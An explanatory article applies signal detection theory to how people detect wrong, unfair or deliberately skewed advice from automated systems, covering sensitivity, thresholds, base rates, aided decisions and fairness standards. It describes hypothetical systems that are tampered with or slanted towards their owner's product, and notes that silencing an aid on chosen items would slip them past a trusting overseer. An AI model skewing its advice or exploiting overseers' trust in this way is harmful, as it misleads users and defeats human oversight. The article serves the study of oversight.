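# Signal detection theory and the human detection of manipulated or biased automated advice

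## What hits, false alarms, sensitivity and threshold measure

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions on imperfect evidence. It separates how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily that person answers "yes", which ordinary scores combine. Psychologists have used it since the 1950s, and researchers in medicine and industrial inspection adopted it later. More recently, researchers have used it to study whether people notice when advice from an automated system is wrong, unfair, or steered towards a goal that nobody has told them about. The person might be a doctor given a program's suggested diagnosis, or a bank clerk who can overrule a program's decision on a loan.

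A detection rate alone doesn't show whether an overseer (the person who checks a system's output and may reject it) can tell faulty advice from good advice. An overseer who rejects everything catches every fault without showing any ability to recognise one, and an overseer who tosses a coin catches about half. To assess that ability, we also need to know how often the same person rejects good advice.

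Research on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while busy with another task, long did not measure the false-alarm rate. Experimenters showed people an unexpected object and counted how many reported it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, added trials with no unexpected object. In one of their experiments, 71% of the people shown an extra object said they had noticed something, as did 7.2% of the people shown none. They used both rates to show that people, as a group, leaned towards saying they had noticed nothing. In another experiment, 29% of participants denied noticing a red line, but 64% of these participants were right when they had to name the side it had appeared on, where guessing gives 50%. So a person can answer "no" despite having some evidence, because they want more before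 answering "yes".

Engineers developed the mathematics to measure how well a receiver, such as a radar set, could distinguish a real signal from noise. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, dates the earliest papers to 1954. Much earlier, in 1860, Gustav Fechner, a founder of psychophysics (the measurement of sensation), had proposed that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random from one lift to the next, so people sometimes misjudge which of two weights is heavier even though they never guess. A 1966 textbook by David Green and John Swets combined the engineering and psychological work.

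### Four outcomes and one threshold

The state that a person is trying to detect is the signal. For automated advice, that usually means advice that is wrong, unfair or steered. A case without a fault is a noise trial. Two states and two possible answers make four outcomes:

| | Overseer reports a fault | Overseer reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is faulty (signal) | Hit | Miss |
| Advice is sound (noise trial) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

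The term "correct rejection" is confusing in this setting, because an overseer who makes one has accepted the advice and rejected only the idea that something is wrong with it.

The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of faulty cases. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of sound cases. Misses and correct rejections add no information, since their rates are 1 − H and 1 − F. Neither calculation uses the base rate, the share of all cases that are faulty, though it should strongly affect how suspicious a person is.

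To explain H and F, the theory treats the strength of evidence as a single quantity. In Landy's example, someone peering down a street on a foggy night combines footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline into one measure of how strongly the evidence suggests that a person is approaching. An overseer's evidence of a fault might come from a dose that looks high, a source that does not quite fit the claim, or a product that keeps appearing in the recommendations. The strength of the evidence varies for both sound and faulty advice, and the two distributions overlap because some sound advice looks odd and some faulty advice looks fine. In the standard version, both distributions are bell curves of equal width, with the curve for faulty advice further to the right. The overseer picks a threshold and reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds it.

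*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which noise trials have a mean of 0, signal trials have a mean of 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. In this example, 93.32% of signal trials exceed the threshold (hits), as do 30.85% of noise trials (false alarms). Both rates rise if the threshold is lowered and fall if it is raised. Hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the two distributions overlap less.

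An experimenter has to run this in reverse, because H and F are visible and the curves are not. The tool for that is the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(p) is the point, counted in standard deviations from the middle, that has the share p of the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The two formulas are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

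c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

In the example above, 30.85% of noise trials exceed the threshold, so the threshold lies half a standard deviation above their average. This distance is −z(F). Since 93.32% of signal trials exceed the threshold, their average lies another 1.5 standard deviations above it, which is z(H). The sensitivity, d', is the sum of the two distances, 2. Measured from the noise average, the threshold is at 0.5 and the midpoint between the two averages is at 1, so c, the threshold minus the midpoint, is −0.5. A c of zero means that the person has no response bias, or leaning toward either answer. A negative c means that the person readily reports faults ("liberal" in the literature), and a positive c means that the person requires stronger evidence ("conservative").

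### Two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers check a mixture of tampered and clean recommendations.

| | Tampered items flagged (H) | Clean items flagged (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Reviewer B | 60% | 10% | 1.54 | 0.51 |

For A, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25, so d' is 0.84 + 0.25, about 1.10. For B, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d' of 1.54. A catches more tampering, but B is better at telling tampered from clean, and misses more only because B needs more evidence before reporting tampering.

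A manager who saw only the detection rates would send B for training, although A is worse at telling tampered items from clean ones. If B lowered the threshold for flagging until B flagged 40% of clean items, as A already does, B would catch 90% of the tampered ones. If A raised the threshold until A flagged only 10% of clean items, A would catch about 43% of the tampered ones.

Percentage correct does not solve the problem. With equal numbers of tampered and clean items, A scores 70% and B 75%, which happens to rank them correctly by sensitivity. But if B becomes so cautious that only 1% of clean items are flagged, B catches 21% of the tampered ones and scores 60%, well below A, with the same sensitivity as before. Stanislaw and Todorov list the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the difference between them and the proportion correct as measures that all mix sensitivity with bias. The same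 problem arises when testing language models. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models call a software tool at the right times. Two models had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although one hardly ever called the tool and the other called it most of the time.

Mistaking a change in response bias for a change in sensitivity can lead to the wrong remedy. Quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a change in response bias, so a remedy for declining sensitivity would fail. They also describe the alarm in the 1940s when radiologists disagreed over the same X-rays, which researchers later found was partly because they used different thresholds. Instructions to juries on the meaning of reasonable doubt changed their willingness to convict but not their ability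 to tell guilty from innocent defendants. Response bias can also differ between experts and novices. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* notes that fingerprint experts more often answered "different" and novices more often answered "same".

Because c measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, it depends on how obvious the faults are and can change even when the overseer's threshold does not. An overseer whose threshold lies one standard deviation above the average for sound advice flags 16% of that advice. If the faults are glaring (d' of 3), this person catches 98% of them and c is −0.5. If the faults are subtle (d' of 1), the same person with the same threshold catches half and c is +0.5. Dong and colleagues make this point about tests for language models, where c depends on each test's mix of examples and does not carry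 over to another test. Comparing c is much safer within one experiment that uses the same items in every condition.

Some studies report β instead of c. β is the height of the signal curve at the threshold divided by the height of the noise curve there, and its natural logarithm equals c times d'. β is about 0.72 for A and about 2.2 for B. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now prefer c, since β changes with sensitivity.

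### The curve behind a single pair of rates

A reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate give one point on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very lax. The curve runs from the lower left, where the person flags nothing, to the upper right, where the person flags everything. It follows the diagonal if the person cannot tell the two kinds of advice apart, and bows further towards the upper left corner as sensitivity increases. Response bias determines where on the curve the person operates.

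The area under the curve sums up sensitivity in one number, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfection. It also has a concrete meaning. Show someone one tampered and one clean recommendation side by side, and the area is the probability that this person picks out the tampered one. Landy sketches why. Cut the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each position of the threshold. The height of a strip is the share of signal trials whose evidence falls just at that position, and its width is the share of noise trials whose evidence falls below it. Adding up the strips gives the chance that a randomly chosen signal trial has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen noise trial. For bell curves of equal width, with Φ as the reverse of z (it turns a position back into a proportion),

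area = Φ(d' / √2)

which comes to about 0.78 for Reviewer A and 0.86 for Reviewer B.

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates determines the whole curve only if we assume that the two bell curves have equal width. To trace the curve from data, an experimenter needs several thresholds from the same people. The experimenter can get these by telling people to be more or less cautious or by changing the rewards, but confidence ratings take less work. With a five-point scale from "sure it is sound" to "sure it is faulty", the analyst can count only the top rating as a report, then the top two, and so on, which yields four points on the curve.

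### Perfect scores and unequal spreads

An overseer who catches every fault breaks the formula, since z(100%) is infinite. So does one who never raises a false alarm. This happens often in short experiments. The log-linear correction adds half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one case to each total:

H* = (hits + 0.5) / (faulty cases + 1)

F* = (false alarms + 0.5) / (sound cases + 1)

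The correction for extreme hit and false-alarm rates changes d' little when neither rate is extreme. In Landy's example, with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials, it lowers d' from 1.169 to 1.147. Stanislaw and Todorov report that its advocates want it applied to everyone, whether or not their rates are extreme. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, however, applies it only where a rate equals 0 or 1.

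When someone catches every fault, the corrected d' depends considerably on the number of trials. Someone who catches 10 faults out of 10 and flags 2 sound items out of 10 gets a d' of 2.44 after the log-linear correction. With 100 out of 100 and 20 out of 100, the same percentages give 3.41. Another correction, which replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials, has the same problem. In one experiment of *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant*, the highest possible d' was 3.18 in one condition and 1.93 in another because the second had fewer trials. When faults are scarce, the log-linear correction can also produce a nonzero d' for someone who doesn't distinguish faulty items from sound ones. For example, an overseer who rejects all of 10 faulty and all of 90 sound recommendations gets corrected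 rates of 95.5% and 99.5%, which give a d' of about −0.85.

The assumption of equal spread is harder to patch. Stanislaw and Todorov call it particularly suspect, and a single pair of rates cannot test it. It may well fail for tampered advice, which can range from crude to nearly invisible while sound advice stays much the same. Suppose sound advice has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and faulty advice has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. A strict overseer with a threshold at 2 gets 40% hits and 2% false alarms, so the formula gives a d' of 1.75. With the threshold at 1, the rates are 60% and 16%, and d' is 1.25. With the threshold at 0 they are 77% and 50%, and d' is 0.75. The evidence is identical throughout. A warning that did nothing except make this person more suspicious would look, in a table of results, as if it had damaged discernment. (If sound advice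 were the more varied kind, the same warning would look like an improvement.)

Confidence ratings also help here, because the ROC curve they produce becomes a straight line when plotted as z(H) against z(F). The slope of that line is the spread of the noise trials divided by the spread of the signal trials. A slope of 1 supports the standard formula. Otherwise, the analyst can calculate the area under the curve from the line as Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²)), which in the example just given is 0.75 wherever the threshold lies. Some researchers use A', a measure that does not assume bell curves, but Stanislaw and Todorov describe it as controversial. When a study reports one pair of rates per condition, a modest change in d' is somewhat suspect if c also changes a lot.

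### What a study counts as the signal

The formulas apply to any two states of the world, and studies of automated advice have treated quite different things as the signal.

In many of these studies, the signal is an event in the world, such as a tumour in a scan or a theme in an interview transcript, and the system's output is one more clue to it. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person makes the best use of this clue by keeping two thresholds, a lower one for cases where the system has raised an alarm and a higher one for cases where it has not. In the tumour example, d' measures how well the person distinguishes scans with tumours from healthy ones. If the system catches 90% of tumours and raises an alarm on 10% of healthy scans, a radiologist who copies its answers without looking at the scans scores a d' of about 2.56 but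 catches none of the system's mistakes.

Other studies treat the wrong output as the signal, so a hit means detecting a wrong output. The radiologist who copies the system would score zero on this measure. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse human oversight as the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs, though people may disagree about which outputs are unfair. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* takes the same approach to an office task in which participants checked information that an AI had extracted.

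An observer can also classify the system itself. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, an AI teammate is the signal and a human teammate is the noise, and the judgement concerns the source of the messages rather than the truth of any one of them. Detecting a skewed system, one whose output slants systematically in some direction, also requires classifying the system. If a program that recommends savings accounts favours its owner's, ninety-five of a hundred recommendations might still suit the customer well. A customer who turns down the other five has detected bad outputs, perhaps without suspecting a pattern. Another customer may work out that the program is skewed and still accept the ninety-five. A program that isn't skewed also makes mistakes, and catching those gives no evidence of skew.

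This last kind of detection is hard to measure because it requires honest systems for comparison, and a person gives only one judgement per system, however many recommendations the system makes. Nartker and colleagues also had few judgements per person, because the same unexpected object cannot surprise anyone twice. They pooled one trial from each of thousands of people into what they call a "super subject", so the resulting d' describes a group. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only for people of comparable sensitivity and bias, which researchers cannot check with one trial per person.

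### Which answer counts as the hit

Even with the signal settled, researchers can code the answers in two directions. One may count rejecting bad advice as the hit, another accepting good advice. The second coding turns the hit rate into 1 − F (good advice accepted) and the false-alarm rate into 1 − H (bad advice accepted). Because the bell curve is symmetrical, z(1 − p) equals −z(p). Hence

d' = z(1 − F) − z(1 − H) = z(H) − z(F)

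c = −0.5 [z(1 − F) + z(1 − H)] = +0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity stays the same and c changes sign. Reviewer A, at −0.29 for readiness to flag, becomes +0.29 for reluctance to accept.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count accepting correct advice as a hit. They pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions and looked at cases where a person's own answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. That is 34% hits and 20% false alarms, which gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. If rejecting wrong advice is counted as the hit instead, there are 80% hits and 66% false alarms, d' is the same, and c is −0.63. Either way, people could barely tell good advice from bad and mostly stuck to their own answer.

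The choice of cases can also change the sign of c. Those percentages leave out every case in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was wrong in about 23% of all cases, but it was both wrong and in disagreement with the person in only 13%. If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, then they rejected roughly 45% of all the wrong advice and 18% of all the correct advice. With rejection as the hit, that makes c about +0.5, which indicates a reluctance to reject advice. These figures are rough because they average over very different tasks, but the same data can support both the claim that people reject AI advice too readily and the claim that they let most bad advice through.

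Smaller differences in convention also cause confusion. Some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula for c. Landy measures the threshold from the average of the noise trials instead of from the midpoint, so c is +0.385 in his worked example but would be −0.20 by the formula used here.

Rewording a question may change people's answers, because the threshold measure c also reflects any preference for the word "yes" or "no". Dong and colleagues tested 16 language models for this preference by asking both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. In four of the models, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "No". The other twelve stayed reluctant under both wordings. Researchers who ask overseers only "Is anything wrong with this advice?" cannot distinguish a high threshold from a habit of saying no.

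## Where the best threshold lies when faults are rare

Overseers who almost never report a fault may be doing their job well. If one recommendation in a hundred is faulty, most of those that look odd are still sound, so an overseer who rejects every odd-looking one mostly rejects good advice. In signal detection theory, the best threshold is the amount of evidence an overseer should require before rejecting a recommendation, and it depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

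### Deriving the rule

Take an overseer looking at one recommendation. If it is faulty, flagging it brings the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is sound, flagging it gives up the value of a correct rejection and incurs the cost of a false alarm. So flagging is the better choice when

P(faulty, given the evidence) × (value of hit + cost of miss) > P(sound, given the evidence) × (value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)

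Bayes' theorem supplies the two probabilities. The odds that the advice is faulty, after seeing the evidence, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often faulty advice produces evidence of exactly this strength than sound advice does. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule: flag when

likelihood ratio > [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

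*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the formula to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* gives a version that counts only how bad each of the two errors is. If faulty and sound cases are equally common and it matters twice as much to be right about the faulty ones, the right-hand side is 1/2, so the overseer should flag a case even when the evidence points somewhat towards sound advice. If a third of cases are faulty and it matters equally to be right about both kinds, the right-hand side is 2.

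The right-hand side is the best value of β, the ratio of the two curves' heights at the threshold. It is also the slope of the ROC curve at the point where the overseer should operate. Rare faults call for a steep slope, which puts the best point near the lower left corner, where the overseer flags very little. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, convert this into a position. Measured from the midpoint between the two curves, the best threshold is

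c = [ln(P(sound) / P(faulty)) + ln(stakes ratio)] / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm and the stakes ratio is the second bracket of the rule. Because d' is in the denominator, an overseer with poor evidence should lean much further towards the commoner answer than an overseer with good evidence.

Maniscalco and colleagues insist that a threshold is optimal only for a stated goal. Swets and colleagues mention another goal an organisation might choose, which is to catch as many faults as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below, say, 10%. An overseer with a d' of 1.5 would then catch 59% of faults, and the threshold would not depend on the base rate.

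The formula also works only if both brackets of the stakes ratio are positive. Suppose a manager reprimands a clerk for every flag, justified or not, and nobody ever traces a miss back to the clerk. The clerk then gains nothing by flagging a faulty case, so the clerk's own best choice is never to flag, however strong the evidence. The bank's best threshold may be quite different, because the bank pays for the misses.

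### One tampered case in a hundred

Suppose someone has tampered with one recommendation in every hundred. The table gives the best thresholds for overseers with a d' of 1.5 and a d' of 3, under two assumptions about the stakes. In the rows marked "50 to 1", being right about a tampered case matters 50 times as much as being right about a clean one. This would be so if a miss did 50 times as much harm as a false alarm and correct answers brought no benefit.

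| Sensitivity (d') | Stakes | Best c | Tampered cases flagged | Clean cases flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Equal | 3.06 | 1% | 0.007% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 50 to 1 | 0.46 | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| 3 | Equal | 1.53 | 49% | 0.12% | 80% |
| 3 | 50 to 1 | 0.23 | 90% | 4% | 18% |

If 1% of cases are tampered with, missing a tampered case is as bad as rejecting a clean one, and d' is 1.5, the best possible overseer misses 99% of the tampering. Someone who accepts everything without looking is right 99% of the time, and the best overseer improves on that by about four cases in 100,000. An overseer is hardly worth employing under these conditions unless missing a tampered case is much worse than rejecting a clean one.

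If a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm, oversight is worth having. Over 10,000 cases, the best overseer misses 38 tampered cases and wrongly flags about 1,130 clean ones. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, these errors total roughly 3,050 units, compared with 5,000 for accepting everything and 9,900 for rejecting everything. But only 62 of the overseer's roughly 1,190 flags are correct.

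The share of flags that are right, often called the positive predictive value, follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The odds that a flag is right equal the base-rate odds multiplied by H/F. In the example, H/F is about 5.4 and the base-rate odds are 1 to 99, so the odds that a flag is right are about 1 to 18. A colleague who investigates these flags will find nothing wrong about 19 times out of 20 and may well conclude that the overseer is paranoid, although no other threshold would serve the organisation better. Even for the overseer with a d' of 3, more than four out of five flags are wrong.

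The rule can also be stated as a probability. With stakes of 50 to 1, the overseer should flag any case with more than a 1 in 51 chance, about 2%, of having been tampered with. In a breast cancer example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts on any probability above 5% finds 80% of cancers and gives false alarms for 20% of women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises these figures to 95% and 50%. By the formula, the 5% threshold makes sense if being right about a woman with cancer matters 19 times as much as being right about a woman without it, and the 2% threshold makes sense if it matters 49 times as much.

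The base rate matters for reading experiments too. If half the recommendations in a laboratory study are faulty and the stakes are equal, the best threshold for a d' of 1.5 is the midpoint, with 77% hits and 23% false alarms. The same person, given a job where one case in a hundred is faulty and the same stakes, should catch 1%. So a high detection rate in the laboratory doesn't carry over to the job, and a low one on the job is no sign that the person has become worse at recognising faults. (How people in fact behave when faults are rare or the watch is long is an empirical matter, and they may adjust far less than the formula recommends.)

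### How justified trust moves the threshold

So far the signal has been a fault in the advice. If the signal is instead a tumour in a scan, a radiologist with a diagnostic aid does best with two thresholds, one for each answer the aid can give, and the formula gives the distance between them.

Suppose the aid raises an alarm on 84% of scans with tumours and 16% of healthy ones. An alarm is then about 5.3 times as likely on a scan with a tumour as on a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds of a tumour by 5.3. The absence of an alarm divides the odds by the same number. In the formula for c, either result changes the base-rate term by ln 5.3, or 1.67. A radiologist whose own reading of the scans has a d' of 1.5 should lower the threshold by 1.67/1.5, about 1.1 units, after an alarm, and raise it by the same amount when there is no alarm.

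If half the scans show tumours, and misses and false alarms are equally serious, the radiologist alone is right 77% of the time, the aid alone 84%, and a radiologist who uses the aid with the two best thresholds 87%. This assumes that the aid's mistakes are independent of the radiologist's. If the same shadows mislead both, the thresholds should shift less.

Suppose someone alters the aid so that it raises alarms on certain healthy scans. The radiologist doesn't know this and keeps the same two thresholds, with eyesight and skill unchanged. The radiologist now calls a tumour on 64% of those scans, compared with 23% when working alone. If the person instead stops the aid from raising alarms on chosen tumours, the radiologist finds 36% of them, down from 77%.

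The numbers are the same if the signal is a wrong alarm. In this example 16% of the aid's alarms are wrong, so the best threshold for rejecting an alarm is 1.1 units on the strict side. At that threshold, the radiologist rejects 36% of the wrong alarms and 3% of the right ones. Trusting an aid, in this sense, means believing that its faults are rare. If 99% of its alarms were right, the best threshold for rejecting one would be 3.06, and the radiologist would reject about 1% of the wrong ones, like the overseer in the first row of the table.

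Telling the radiologist that tampering occurs would also barely change the best threshold. If someone reverses the aid's answer on a random 1% of scans, the aid is still right about 83% of the time, and the best shift falls by only 0.03 units. To resist tampering without losing the benefit of an honest aid, a user needs evidence about which cases are affected, because trusting the aid slightly less on every case hardly changes the decisions.

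Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, trace the idea that an aided person should keep two thresholds to a 1985 paper by Robinson and Sorkin. Joachim Meyer later called the two threshold shifts compliance and reliance. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) reported that people used a warning system's information less than optimally whether or not it was valid, and suggested that trust in such systems has two dimensions. Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alarm, and corresponds to how far the threshold drops after one. Reliance is not acting when the system gives no alarm, and corresponds to how far the threshold rises in that case.

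The best compliance and the best reliance can differ a great deal, because the aid's designers also have to choose a threshold. In one experiment, Douer and Meyer used an aid that raised an alarm on 99.6% of defective items but also on 65% of intact ones. An alarm from this aid multiplies the odds of a defect by only about 1.5, while silence divides them by roughly 90. For a person with a d' of 1, the best compliance is about 0.4 units and the best reliance about 4.5. This person can easily overrule the alarms. But anyone who could silence the aid on chosen items would get nearly all of them past the person, who has good reason to trust the silence.

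Douer and Meyer ran another experiment to test whether people shift their thresholds by the right amount. Sixty students sorted rectangles into long ("defective") and short ("intact"), while a red or green light showed how an aid had classified each one. Forty percent of the rectangles were defective, and the researchers controlled both the students' sensitivity and the aid's.

| Student's d' | Aid's d' | Gap between the two thresholds: best | Gap: actual | Joint d': best | Joint d': actual |
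|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students with poor evidence and a good aid shifted only about half as far as they should have, and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to students overestimating their own ability. The same reluctance to shift would have helped them if the aid had been tampered with, but not because they had noticed the tampering.

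In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) ran a similar task with 80 students, whose own d' was about 1.8. Half had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and half had one that was right 70% of the time. By the formula, the best shift in each direction is about 1.2 units for the better aid and 0.5 for the weaker one. With the better aid, students who learned after each decision whether they had been right shifted by 1.1 and 1.2 units in the two directions, which is close to ideal, while students without this feedback shifted by only 0.8 and 0.6.

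With the weaker aid, the shifts ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and the joint d' fell to 1.6, below what the students achieved alone. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students overused this aid and should have ignored it. But according to the formula, if the aid's errors were independent of the students', shifts of about 0.5 were right and should have raised d' to nearly 2. In that case, the average size of the shift can't explain the loss. Students may have moved their thresholds erratically from one item to the next, or looked less carefully at the items once they had help.

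### Pooling over cases

A slight skew is almost impossible to detect from a single recommendation, but it becomes easier to detect over many. Suppose a savings program that treats customers fairly recommends its owner's account 30% of the time, and a skewed one does so 40% of the time. The signal is now a skewed program. A customer can learn very little from one recommendation, because a difference of 10 percentage points is small compared with the random variation between recommendations. The d' per case is about 0.2. Given one recommendation from each program, a customer would correctly identify the skewed program about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

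Now let the customer add up the evidence from n cases. Each case from the skewed program contributes d' more, on average, than a case from the fair one, so the two averages end up n × d' apart. Random variation grows more slowly because some of it cancels out, and the standard deviation of a total of n independent cases is only √n times that of one case. Dividing the distance by the spread gives

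d' for n cases = (n × d') / √n = d' × √n

A skew of 0.2 per case gives a d' of 1.0 after 25 cases and 2.0 after 100. After 100 cases, the fair program has recommended its owner's account about 30 times, give or take 5, and the skewed one about 40 times. An observer would tell the two apart 92% of the time.

A d' of 2.0, reached after 100 cases, is still not much if skewed programs are rare. If one program in a hundred is skewed and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best observer at that point catches only 10% of the skewed programs. After 400 cases d' is 4.0, and the best observer catches 80% of them and is right about nine times in ten when flagging a program.

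This growth depends on several assumptions, and everyday use of an assistant probably violates most of them. One is that the cases are independent. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice artificially doubles its weight, and a run of recommendations could easily repeat information. For example, if the owner's account really did pay the best interest that spring, every recommendation in those months might have favoured it for that same legitimate reason. If the random part of the evidence has a correlation of just 0.05 between any two cases, the d' after 100 cases is 0.8 instead of 2.0, and it never exceeds 0.9 however many cases the observer adds.

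The skew also has to be consistent across customers. If the program favours its owner's account for only a quarter of customers, such as those with large deposits, an observer who adds up all 100 cases gets a d' of 0.5, while one who knows to look only at those 25 customers gets 1.0. A program that pushes some customers towards an expensive account and others towards a cheap one may show no skew in the total.

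Combining evidence across cases also requires a record, because few people can remember a hundred recommendations, let alone how suspicious each one looked. If the strength of the evidence varies from case to case and the observer records only "suspicious" or "fine", splitting the cases at the midpoint, the d' after 100 cases drops from 2.0 to about 1.6. A customer who asks for savings advice once a year would need 25 years to reach a d' of 1.0, while a bank or regulator with access to the logs could collect that many cases in minutes.

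Finally, the observer needs to know what unskewed output looks like. Forty recommendations in a hundred cases are suspicious only to someone who knows that a fair program would have made thirty. Swets and colleagues discuss a similar problem in evaluating diagnostic tests. If doctors use a scanner's own results to help decide which patients were really ill, the scanner looks more accurate than it is. In the same way, a customer who has learned what a normal recommendation looks like from the skewed program will find its output normal, no matter how many cases they see.

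## What it takes to treat unfairness as a signal

To recognise a skewed program, an observer has to know what a fair one would have produced. People often disagree about that when the program makes decisions about people. Langer and colleagues nevertheless propose treating unfair outputs like inaccurate ones. They argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and they count both inaccuracy and unfairness as errors.

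Signal detection theory is straightforward to apply to inaccuracies. If a system calls a scan healthy, a biopsy can show whether there was a tumour. There is no comparable test for whether a job applicant was rejected unfairly. As Langer and colleagues point out, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness, and that choice determines which reports of unfairness count as hits.

### One set of recommendations, two verdicts

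Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. The system recommends everyone who is qualified and no one else, which comes to 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. An overseer who reports that the system is unfair scores a hit if fairness requires equal selection rates, because the system selects 60% of one group and 30% of the other. The same report is a false alarm if fairness requires equal error rates, because the system makes no errors in either group.

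The system could equalise the selection rates by recommending 45 people from each group, but it would have to reject 15 qualified people from group A and recommend 15 unqualified people from group B. Qualified applicants would then face a 25% chance of wrongful rejection in group A and none in group B, so the system would now be fair by selection rate and unfair by wrongful rejection rate.

A better selection method would not remove the conflict. Suppose the system recommends a share t of qualified applicants and a share f of unqualified ones, with both shares the same in the two groups, as equal error rates require. It then selects 0.6t + 0.4f of group A and 0.3t + 0.7f of group B. The difference is 0.3(t − f), which is zero only if the system recommends unqualified applicants as often as qualified ones. Hauer, Adler and Zweig, who study how to assure the fairness of automated decisions,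 also note that different fairness measures can reflect conflicting views of what is fair.

The choice of fairness standard can reverse a measurement of sensitivity. Suppose a researcher shows an overseer many batches of recommendations, half with unequal selection rates and half with unequal error rates. The overseer objects mainly to unequal selection rates, and flags 80% of the first kind and 30% of the second. If the researcher uses equal selection rates as the standard, d' is 1.37. If the researcher uses equal error rates, the hits and false alarms swap and d' is −1.37, which is worse than guessing. The criterion, c, is −0.16 either way. If half the overseers in a study held each view, their pooled answers would flag 55% of both kinds, and d' would be zero. The overseers would appear unable to detect unfairness because they disagreed about what it was.

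The fairness standard also determines what an overseer needs to see. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, distinguish individual fairness, where people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, from group fairness, where groups receive proportionally similar outcomes. An overseer needs a comparable applicant to check individual fairness and the whole batch to check group fairness, because one rejection is almost no evidence of a selection rate. A doctor who sees one patient at a time doesn't have the whole batch. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed than physicians under time pressure to detect problems that only show up across many cases.

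Even a whole batch of decisions may be too small to show that a system is unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring example from Langer and colleagues, in which a system's provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but an overseer may still judge the selection fair. A system that gave every applicant the same 35% chance would break the rule to the women's disadvantage in about 36% of such batches. If the signal is defined as a batch that breaks the 80% rule, the overseer can detect it with a calculator, but one such batch of this size is weak evidence that the system is skewed.

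### When the law has not settled the answer

Laux and Ruschemeier use the example to argue that the provider's 80% rule doesn't bind the overseer, whose task under the European Union's AI Act includes protecting the applicants' fundamental rights. To decide whether a group has suffered discrimination, EU courts have relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act's binding part never defines fairness. The provider, the organisation using the system, the legislature and the courts may therefore each judge fairness differently. Decisions within legal proceedings have no independent right answer, because the only way to assess the outcome of one legal procedure is through another.

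Laux and Ruschemeier ask how anyone could prove that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, had distorted an overseer's decision. Proving this requires knowing what the overseer would have decided without the bias.

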